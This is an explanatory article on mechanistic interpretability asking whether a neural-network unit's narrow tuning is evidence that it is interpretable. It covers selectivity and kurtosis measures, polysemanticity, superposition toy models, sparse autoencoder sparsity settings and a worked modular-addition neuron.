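# Narrow Tuning as Evidence That a Neural Network Unit Is Interpretable

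## What do narrow tuning, interpretability and importance mean?

Artificial neural networks learn from examples and store what they learn as a very large set of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers do. One of its oldest methods is to pick a single component of a network, collect the inputs that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. In the 2010s researchers mostly did this by eye. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they found components of text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

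Some components are narrowly tuned, meaning they respond strongly to a small part of the inputs or labels tested and only weakly to the rest. Researchers often take narrow tuning as a sign that a component has a meaning a person can state, so that it can be called a "comma detector" or a "dog detector". This inference may well be right much of the time, but it combines several claims that can be true or false separately: that the component responds to few things, that it responds to one thing, that somebody can describe that thing, and that the network would do worse without the component.

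### Units, activations and features

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. A unit is one measured component of the network, usually one position in such a list, and its activation is its value for a given input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every unit has an activation at every token.

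Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write out the arithmetic for the neurons of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. A neuron takes the list x that reaches its layer and computes

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

Here w_in is a list of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that lets large positive numbers through and reduces large negative ones to almost zero. The model then multiplies the activation by a second learned list, w_out, and adds the result to what the later layers receive. So a neuron's input side determines when it is active, and its output side determines what its activity does. It is easy to look at only one side and draw conclusions about the other.

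In image networks, the unit is often a convolutional channel. The network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of activations that researchers commonly average into a single number.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the language model GPT-2 that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Dreyer and colleagues found a less clear-cut example in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Unit 1929 in its second-to-last layer is highly active for pictures of lipstick and for pictures of wild boars, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

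A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "text in French" or "an edge at this angle". But He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the word for the representation, so the feature is the edge detector, not the edge. They also point out that features need not correspond one-to-one with units. The comma neuron seems to represent one feature and the lipstick unit two, and a single feature can also be spread over many units.

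### Few classes, few inputs, few output tokens

A unit has to be narrow in something, and researchers have measured at least three different somethings under more or less the same name.

Class selectivity concerns labels. It is how much more a unit responds on average to its preferred labelled class than to the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a formula from neuroscience:

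class selectivity = (mean for the preferred class − mean for the rest) / (sum of the two means)

A unit with a mean activation of 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. As long as activations are never negative, the score runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). Morcos and colleagues note that it is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. A unit can also score close to 1 while responding to more than one class. If a unit in a 1,000-class classifier responds equally to lipstick and wild boars and never to anything else, it scores 0.998, because the second class barely raises the average over the other 999 classes.

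Activation frequency is the share of inputs on which a unit is active, and it can be measured without labels. A low value is called sparse activity. Researchers often also report kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few are extreme. It is the average of the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A unit that is fully on for 1% of inputs and off for the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, but so does a unit that is on for 99% of inputs and off for 1%. Kurtosis alone therefore cannot establish sparse activity, and one also has to check whether the extreme values lie above or below the mean. Gurnee and colleagues checked this over 100 million tokens. In neurons that had close counterparts in separately trained copies of GPT-2, the values before the function σ were usually below zero and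 occasionally far above zero. The other neurons mostly had a kurtosis of about 3.

The remaining measure concerns a neuron's output and needs no input data. In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Multiplying a neuron's w_out by the matrix that produces those scores shows, approximately, which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, call the result the vocabulary projection and compute its kurtosis across the whole vocabulary. A high value means the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others. Gurnee and colleagues describe a GPT-2 neuron that raises the scores of years (whole numbers between 1700 and 2050).

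These measures can disagree about the same unit. A unit in an image network that detects a photographer's watermark, which appears on one picture in a thousand and equally often in every class, would have very sparse activity but class selectivity close to zero. The comma neuron is narrowly tuned on its input side, but we can't infer from that alone which tokens it promotes. Image classifiers have no vocabulary to project onto, so a team comparing text and image networks has to switch measures. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used vocabulary kurtosis for language models. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the twenty pictures that most activated each neuron and had it judge whether the pictures shared one coherent visual feature.

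### Monosemantic, interpretable, important

A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent feature, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example of a polysemantic unit, which is active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, three things with no known property in common. *PURE* (2024) uses another example, a unit that responds to dogs and mazes.

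One common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. Polysemanticity is an observation about one unit's responses, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about how a whole layer represents features, though people often use the words interchangeably.

Interpretability is a separate idea. A unit is interpretable if it has a short description that correctly predicts when it is active and, on a stricter reading, what its activity does. Prediction is the hard part. Dravid and colleagues took a neuron from the language model Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to the programming language JavaScript. They ranked functions from a collection of code in several languages by how strongly each activated the neuron, then selected from the top until they had as much text as the collection's JavaScript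 portion. The selection matched the real JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored only 0.09 on the same test, against 0.06 for random selection, apparently because it responds to web-programming syntax in general and to related languages. Someone who looked at only a few strongly activating examples for each neuron might well have labelled both "JavaScript".

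Large networks have too many units to inspect by hand, so researchers have automated the work. A language model reads some of the inputs that activate a unit and writes a description. The automated interpretability score is how well a language model, given that description, predicts where the unit is active. In a variant by Avrahamy and colleagues, a model writes 40 new texts that fit a description and 40 that do not, and the test is whether the neuron is more active on average on the ones that fit. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a description can pass it and still miss most of what the unit does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) warns against checking only the inputs that activate a unit strongly. A unit that responds only to dogs would pass such a check under the description "animals", because its strongest inputs are all animals and the check leaves out the cats that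 don't activate it.

Much recent work scores latents instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. In the common version, training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original activity and penalises the autoencoder for using much activity of its own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard tool, though later tests still find latents with mixed responses. Training also pushes latents to be sparse whether or not they mean anything, so sparse activity is less of a discovery in a latent than in a neuron, which may or may not turn out sparse.

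Causal importance is how much the network's output changes when the unit's activity is changed. The usual test is ablation, in which researchers remove the unit's contribution, usually by fixing its activity at zero or at its mean, and measure the damage to the network's performance. In image networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fixing units at their means did more harm than fixing them at zero. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit tends to do significant damage to accuracy on a few classes, which an overall accuracy figure can hide. Because causal importance is defined without reference to what the unit responds to, a unit can have a clear meaning and no measurable importance.

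### Who decides that a unit has one meaning?

Whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends on the inputs that researchers try. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, fed sentences from four sources to BERT, a language model from 2018, and read the ten that most activated each selected neuron. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about what a song means. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with dates and described historical events. In those from novels, people pulled documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of briefcases and pockets. Each set looked coherent by itself, but across the four sources the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

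Their control is at least as troubling, because the top sentences shared a pattern about as often for random mixtures of neurons, which nobody would expect to mean anything in particular, as for single neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for single neurons and in 27 of 33 sets for random mixtures. They both saw one in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences, so the top sentences did have something in common. Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction, whether a single neuron or a mixture, tend to resemble each other.

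The result also depends on how monosemanticity is measured. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared the units of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on it. They first listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech and counted how many appeared on all four lists. The share was around 38% for the model's own units and 18% for the smaller autoencoder's latents. They also compared the full distributions of a unit's activations across parts of speech. They argue that a unit active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if it is active at clearly different levels for each. This is a generous use of the word, because a unit that separates nouns from verbs in this way still responds to both. For image models, *Sparse Autoencoders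 Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring the average similarity among the pictures that activate a unit, so the result depends on what one counts as similar.

Whether a neuron counts as narrowly tuned also depends on how finely one divides concepts. A neuron that is active for both the lender and the riverside senses of "bank" can be described as mixing two meanings or as cleanly detecting one word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested nine language models and found that two sentences that use the same word in different senses activate more of the same neurons than two sentences that express the same sense with different words. Much of what standard measures count as a response to unrelated concepts may therefore be a response to a single spelling.

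Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, take this further. They treat a concept as simply a set of inputs, so every unit has its own concept, the set of inputs that activate it, and is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for. When they looked for latents of Gemma-2-2B that picked out tokens beginning with a given letter, the latent for "b" also covered "getBean" and "listBox". That latent looks imprecise to someone testing for "begins with b" but fairly clean to someone testing for "has a b near the start". The distinction between monosemantic and polysemantic units still has content, because some sets of inputs, such as lipsticks and wild boars, fit no natural category that anyone has proposed. But a claim that a unit is monosemantic is incomplete unless it comes with a set of inputs, a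 procedure and a level of detail.

With that caution, units fall into four rough cases. The table takes "narrow" in the sense of few inputs.

| | One coherent feature (clean) | Unrelated features (mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Active on few inputs (narrow)** | The Pythia-6.9B neuron for JavaScript | The ResNet-50 unit for lipstick and wild boars |
| **Active on many inputs (broad)** | GPT-2 neurons whose activation depends on how far into the text a token stands | A GPT-2 latent active on 47.5% of inputs, for 232 words from unrelated domains |

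The position neurons come from Gurnee and colleagues, who found them mainly in GPT-2's first few layers. These neurons follow a simple rule that applies to every kind of text. The broad and mixed latent comes from Ait Hou and Hwa, and it shows that a latent can be broad and mixed even after training for sparse activity. Its automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the words that activate it include "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". The lipstick unit's placement is the least certain of the four because it is based only on the unit's strongest responses. The table has no column for causal importance because importance can vary within each cell. Removing two equally narrow and clean units may have entirely different effects.

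### What it takes for narrowness to be evidence

Narrow tuning supports interpretability to the degree that it is more common among interpretable units than among others. Finding that most interpretable units are narrow is not enough, because most uninterpretable units might be narrow too. The comparison has a standard form, the likelihood ratio. Write I for "the unit is interpretable" and N for "the unit is narrowly tuned":

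odds of I, given N = [P(N | I) / P(N | not I)] × odds of I beforehand

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, learning that a unit is narrow leaves the odds that it is interpretable unchanged, and if it is 5, those odds are multiplied by five. The last term is the base rate of interpretable units before considering tuning, written as odds.

Avrahamy and colleagues compared the vocabulary kurtosis of neurons that an earlier team had selected for promoting one coherent concept with that of random neurons from the same layers. In the language model Llama-2-7B, the median concept neuron was at the 90th percentile of the random ones. If neurons above that percentile count as narrow, half the concept neurons are narrow, compared with a tenth of the random neurons, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 5. In another model, OLMo-7B, the median was at the 95th percentile,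 which gives a ratio of about 10. Random neurons can stand in for uninterpretable ones here as long as interpretable ones are rare. Both ratios probably overstate the evidence from narrow tuning, because the concept neurons already had coherent vocabulary projections, and the kurtosis is calculated from those same projections.

We can estimate the base rate from an early attempt at automated description, cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons (1.7%, or odds of about 1 to 58) got an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity. A likelihood ratio of 5 raises those odds to about 5 to 58, so a narrow neuron has roughly an 8% chance of being interpretable. With a ratio of 10, the chance is about 15%. If half of all units had been interpretable to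 begin with, a ratio of 5 would have given 83%.

These figures come from different models and use different standards of interpretability, so they illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates. The 1.7% also depends partly on how well GPT-4 explains neurons, and a better explainer would presumably have found more interpretable ones. But the gap between 8% and 83% comes entirely from the base rate, which there is little reason to think is the same everywhere. Dravid and colleagues found that larger models have more neurons with counterparts in independently trained models, which tend to be the cleaner neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total. If that holds for interpretable neurons generally, an equally narrow neuron in a larger model would start with lower odds of being interpretable.

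## How can a unit that rarely fires respond to unrelated things?

Imagine two units that can only be on or off. Unit A responds to five unrelated features, say lipstick, wild boars, chessboards, lighthouses and zips, each of which appears in a separate 0.1% of the inputs. Unit B responds only to umbrellas, which appear in 0.5% of the inputs. Both units are therefore on for 0.5% of inputs, and they have the same kurtosis too. Researchers often subtract 3 from kurtosis, so that a bell curve scores zero, and call the result excess kurtosis. For an on/off unit with activation frequency p,

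excess kurtosis = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

With p at 0.005, this comes to about 195 for both units. More data won't distinguish them, since the formula depends only on p. Any other statistic that ignores which input produced each activation will fail in the same way.

Class selectivity takes account of the inputs through their labels, but it hardly does better. In an image collection with 1,000 classes of equal size, a unit that responds equally to five classes and to nothing else has a mean response of 1 for its preferred class and 4/999 for the rest, which gives a score of about 0.992. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1, but it also scores about 0.992 if it has a faint background response to everything else, 0.4% as strong as its response to its own class.

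Looking at the inputs is more informative, but it can still miss features. A random sample of ten inputs that activate unit A has about a 48% chance of missing at least one of the five features. Real units also vary in how strongly they respond, and people usually look at the inputs that produce the strongest responses. If lipstick activates the unit slightly more than the other four features do, the top ten inputs may all show lipstick.

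*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) automates the search for neurons in ResNet-50 that respond to unrelated things. Its index is high when the images that most strongly activate a neuron fall into well-separated groups, the groups match labelled categories, and the groups differ in meaning according to CLIP, a model that links images to text. Neurons in later layers scored substantially higher than those in early layers. Because the index is computed from a neuron's strongest images, it can miss a second feature that activates the neuron only moderately.

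### Why rare features end up sharing

None of this shows whether narrow, mixed units are common or just possible, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect them. The researchers wanted to know when a network would represent more features than it has dimensions, and they invented the features so that they would know exactly what there was to represent.

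Each input in their model is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (its number is zero) with some fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

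L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which is the squared error on every feature of every input, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

In the simplest case, a model has one number to represent two features. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The model could use the number for one feature and drop the other. The squared error from the dropped feature then averages 1/3 when that feature is present, or p/3 over all inputs.

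Alternatively, the number could be positive for one feature and negative for the other, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is present, the model restores it perfectly, and ReLU sets the absent one to zero. When both are present, they partly cancel, and the model gets both wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average loss in that case is also 1/3, but it occurs on only a fraction p² of inputs, so the overall loss from sharing is p²/3. For features that appear once in a thousand inputs, this is a thousandth of the loss from dropping one.

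When features are common, dropping one can give a lower loss than sharing. A model that drops a feature can still output that feature's average value, which reduces the loss to p/3 − p²/4. If the shared arrangement keeps the simple weights above, its loss is higher once p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, this threshold falls to 16%.

ReLU is essential here. In a purely linear model, every appearance of one feature would produce a false reading of the other. The error from interference would then grow with p, as the benefit does, so making the features rarer would not change the tradeoff. ReLU can remove the false readings when only one feature is present. The remaining error comes from inputs where both are present, and it grows with p².

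Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two dimensions on five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the model stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring features in this arrangement overlap a little, which causes weak false readings that a negative offset can filter out.

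In the two-feature case, the shared number has opposite signs for the two features, so a researcher who recorded only positive values would think it responded to just one. Neurons that can't go below zero need a different arrangement. For example, four on/off neurons can represent six on/off features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons, since four neurons make six pairs. A later unit can recover a feature by adding the activations of its pair and subtracting 1. The result is 1 if the feature is present and zero or less if a different feature is present alone. Each neuron responds to three unrelated features, but this causes no errors unless two or more features are present at once.

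If each feature is present on 0.1% of inputs, two or more of them coincide on about 15 inputs in a million, and each mixed neuron is active on only about 0.3% of inputs. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 11% of inputs, and sharing neurons is close to useless. The rarity that lets features share neurons with little interference also makes those neurons narrow, so sparse activity is poor evidence against a mixture.

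Under this theory, a narrow unit can still represent a single feature. In the toy model, less important features start sharing dimensions before more important ones do. As the features become rarer or change in importance, the best arrangement switches abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found qualitatively similar behaviour in a different toy model. Of two equally narrow units, the one for the more important feature is therefore more likely to represent only that feature. But both models use synthetic features, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

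### Mixtures without a shortage

Mixtures can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own, so packing features into too few units isn't the only cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes 2024 work in which Lecomte and colleagues studied such mixtures in models with at least as many neurons as features. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

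A network starts training with random weights, so each feature happens to activate some neurons slightly more than others, and training can strengthen those differences. Two features sometimes start out activating the same neuron most strongly. Pressure toward sparse activity, or noise in the neurons, can then keep both features on that neuron, presumably because moving one to a free neuron would temporarily spread it over two neurons, which the pressure discourages.

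Unrelated features may often share a neuron by chance, just as two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. If each of 100 features were assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron on average, and the chance of no sharing would be under 1%. Real training isn't that random, and the review notes that Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings, although they also observed it in trained models. Still, such sharing is a problem for anyone who trains a model so that few neurons fire, hoping that each will mean one thing.

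Features can also mix without any packing because they lie at an angle to the neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose one feature raises neurons 1 and 2 equally, while another raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2. Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as neurons, and a later layer can separate the features without error. We can't tell from a list of the things a neuron responds to which of these causes is at work. As the review points out, showing superposition requires recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions.

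Different arrangements may do equally well in training. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 rare features from a compressed list of 64 numbers, using a layer of 1,024 neurons. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its response to its strongest feature was more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all features. Networks trained at different speeds reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network trained fastest, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

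Their results also give some support for treating narrow tuning as evidence of interpretability. The clean neurons had moderately negative offsets, so weak inputs did not activate them. Most of the mixed neurons responded to most of the features, so they were broadly tuned. At least in this toy network, narrow tuning would have been a good way to identify clean neurons.

### Forcing too few latents to be active

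Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo mixtures by splitting a model's activity into many latents, each rarely active. Whoever trains one chooses, directly or indirectly, how many latents will be active on an average input. Many researchers have treated this number, called L0, as a matter of taste, with lower values giving sparser and supposedly cleaner latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when the number is too low. They built artificial activity from five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The features lay at right angles in a 20-dimensional space, which had more than enough room for them. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

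An autoencoder with an average of 2.0 active latents learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then lowered the average to 1.8 and started the autoencoder from the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a component of feature 0, but not of each other's features.

When an input contains features 0 and 1, the limit may leave only feature 1's latent active. Because feature 0 often occurs with feature 1, the reconstruction is better on average if that latent also adds some of feature 0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature 0 less likely to occur with the others, the four latents subtracted some of it instead. They suggest that in a real language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

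The incentive was strong in a larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With the limit set to 5 active latents, an autoencoder that had learned mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one the researchers built from the correct features had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. Setting the limit too high, at 18, also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

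Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by looking for the sparsity setting at which latents overlap least. In Gemma-2-2B, their estimate matched the setting at which small groups of latents best predicted known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse.

The push for narrower latents causes these mixtures. Unlike the mixtures in Elhage and colleagues' model, which only need features that rarely interfere with each other, these combine features that tend to occur together or tend not to. That probably makes them harder to spot. If a latent for one topic has absorbed part of a related topic, its strongest examples will often contain both, and a reader will see nothing odd.

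### From cats and cars to "John"

The most famous mixed unit, which AISafety.info uses as its example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made it well known in *Zoom In* (2020). The unit comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that researchers used for much of the early work on interpretability. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner components.

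Language models have mixed neurons too. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found some that were active for large collections of seemingly unrelated word sequences. Short phrases are well suited to being represented by the same neuron, because each is rare and two different phrases usually can't end at the same point in a text. A neuron that is active on the last word of both "ice cream" and "prime minister" never has to represent both at once, so the p² penalty in the toy model falls to zero. Such a neuron could respond to many phrases and still be active on very little text.

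Some counts of polysemantic neurons use criteria too loose to show that a neuron responds to unrelated features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class. On film reviews divided into two classes, more than 60% of GPT-2's most active neurons were the same for both. Two random selections would overlap by 30%, and both classes consist of film reviews, so we would expect a large overlap even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

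In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activity and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases into "modes" with similar roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But they described some as "genuinely polysemantic", and their appendix includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode, though the shared ending "-ado" may be a coincidence.

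The same team removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks on each pass and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. They take this sparse activity as one sign that neurons are interpretable. But on Elhage and colleagues' account, sparse activity also makes it easier for unrelated features to share a neuron, so it isn't by itself evidence for clean neurons over mixed ones. The condition for sharing may even become easier to meet as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that had to be kept for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number kept rose about twentyfold.

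The most optimistic estimate of how common these mixtures are comes from Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The 90% is far higher than the 1.7% of GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 could explain well in 2023, but the standards differ, and Cammarata's figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single job.

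### Is the mixture one feature without a name?

The most serious objection concerns that last choice. Many mixed units may respond to a single feature that people have no word for. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a unit that detects entropy, which would look polysemantic to somebody who lacked the concept. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* argues that many supposedly mixed neurons in language models represent one abstract idea. For instance, a model might represent klezmer by combining "traditional music", "Jewish" and something like "clarinet-ish", and a neuron for one of these ingredients would be active for texts that seem unrelated.

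Cammarata now takes this view of the cat-and-car neuron. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he thinks it responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. He also describes neurons that acquire related meanings in steps during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take it for an arbitrary mixture. Sceptics quoted in the news report include Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

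The objection has force, but it is too easy to make, because a common feature can always be found if any set of inputs can count as a concept, as Zhang and colleagues define it. A proposed feature therefore has to predict how the neuron responds to other images. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a suitable V on a shirt collar or a road sign, and much less to a cat or a car photographed from an angle that hides the shape. The proposed feature should also explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

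Zhang and colleagues' latents for initial letters show how such a proposal can fall short. Their latent for "b" seemed to respond to a "b" near the start of a token, and a rule fitted to it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The latent may represent a single concept, but "a b near the start" at best approximates it.

Another approach is to look at larger networks. Elhage and colleagues suggest a working definition of a feature as a property to which a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron. By that definition, if larger networks have separate neurons for cats and for cars but none for the two together, the original neuron probably mixed two features.

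However, a neuron that can be split into narrower ones isn't necessarily an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a neuron for cars in a small network is replaced by neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one, but "car" is still a coherent category. Gorton's split neurons may also have represented coherent categories, since a large dictionary can divide those too. A better test is whether the parts have separate causes. If removing the earlier units that detect whiskers and ears abolished the response to cats but left the response to cars intact, the V-shape account would be hard to defend.

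Words with several senses are a useful test case because we already have names for both the word and its senses. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the sparse autoencoder latents they examined blended different senses of a word. When they filtered out the effect of shared spelling, the senses became easier to distinguish in the models' activity, and edits to the models' knowledge became more selective. So the senses are separable, and separating them makes a practical difference, even though one could call each of these latents a clean detector of a spelling.

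The remaining test looks at a neuron's effects on later layers. A neuron's direct contribution to those layers is always a multiple of the same list, w_out, so only its size and sign can vary. Cats and cars can therefore have different effects through one neuron only if they activate it to different degrees or if later layers combine its output with that of other neurons. Later layers do combine outputs in the six-feature example above, but Cammarata argues that they didn't in InceptionV1. He and Olah had presented a circuit in that model as the first case of superposition. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons for later neurons to reassemble, but he now reports that no later neuron reads the combination.

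Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons by their effect on the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers, John the Ripper and John, share a name, but the questions have little else in common. In both cases the neuron's activation is negative, which reverses the sign of w_out and raises the score of the token "John". The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

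In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This suggests that many neurons that look mixed from their inputs have a single effect on the output, even though their inputs are varied. For example, the "John" neuron's activity is a better predictor that the model is about to write "John" than that it is dealing with the Bible, since questions about hacking tools also activate the neuron.

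## How can a unit that is often active compute something simple?

A unit can be active on half of all inputs and still follow a rule that can be written in one line. The clearest examples come from small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to P − 1 and then start again at 0, so with P = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network behind language models) did this for P = 113. The network placed the numbers around circles and added them by adding angles. Most of its neurons responded to the two inputs in regular waves, rather than to one particular number.

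### One neuron, written out

Simpler networks with one layer of neurons give an even cleaner formula. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that for inputs a and b, each neuron settles into this form, apart from a scale factor:

activation = max(0, cos(2πka/P + φ) + cos(2πkb/P + φ))

effect on the score of answer c = activation × cos(2πkc/P + 2φ)

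The frequency k is the number of complete waves between 0 and P, and the phase φ shifts the wave sideways. The frequency a neuron learns depends on its random starting weights.

With P = 7, k = 1 and φ = 0, the cosines for the numbers 0 to 6 are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. The neuron is active whenever the cosines for a and b add up to more than zero. This happens for 25 of the 49 pairs, including at least one pair for every answer. The average activation is 0.64 when the correct answer is 0 and falls gradually to 0.14 when it is 3 or 4. If we treat the answers as classes, the neuron's class selectivity is only 0.26.

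This neuron can't compute the sum on its own, because whenever it is active it raises the scores of 0, 1 and 6, with 0 always highest, and lowers the rest. But suppose there are seven such neurons, with phases spaced evenly around the circle. For 3 + 5, three of them are active, at 0.78, 1.25 and 0.78. Their combined effects give 1, the correct answer, a score of 0.90, its neighbours 0 and 2 a score of 0.56 each, and the other answers negative scores. The seven neurons get all 49 sums right, although the margin is small when a and b are three steps apart on the circle.

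With 113 numbers, a single frequency is no longer enough in practice, because the answers next to the correct one get 99.8% of its score. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as well as the correct one, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores close to the minimum. Only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for a network of neurons much like these with random phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as neurons are added.

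Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. When they replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's values, the network's loss rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Most descriptions of neurons in language models have not been tested this rigorously.

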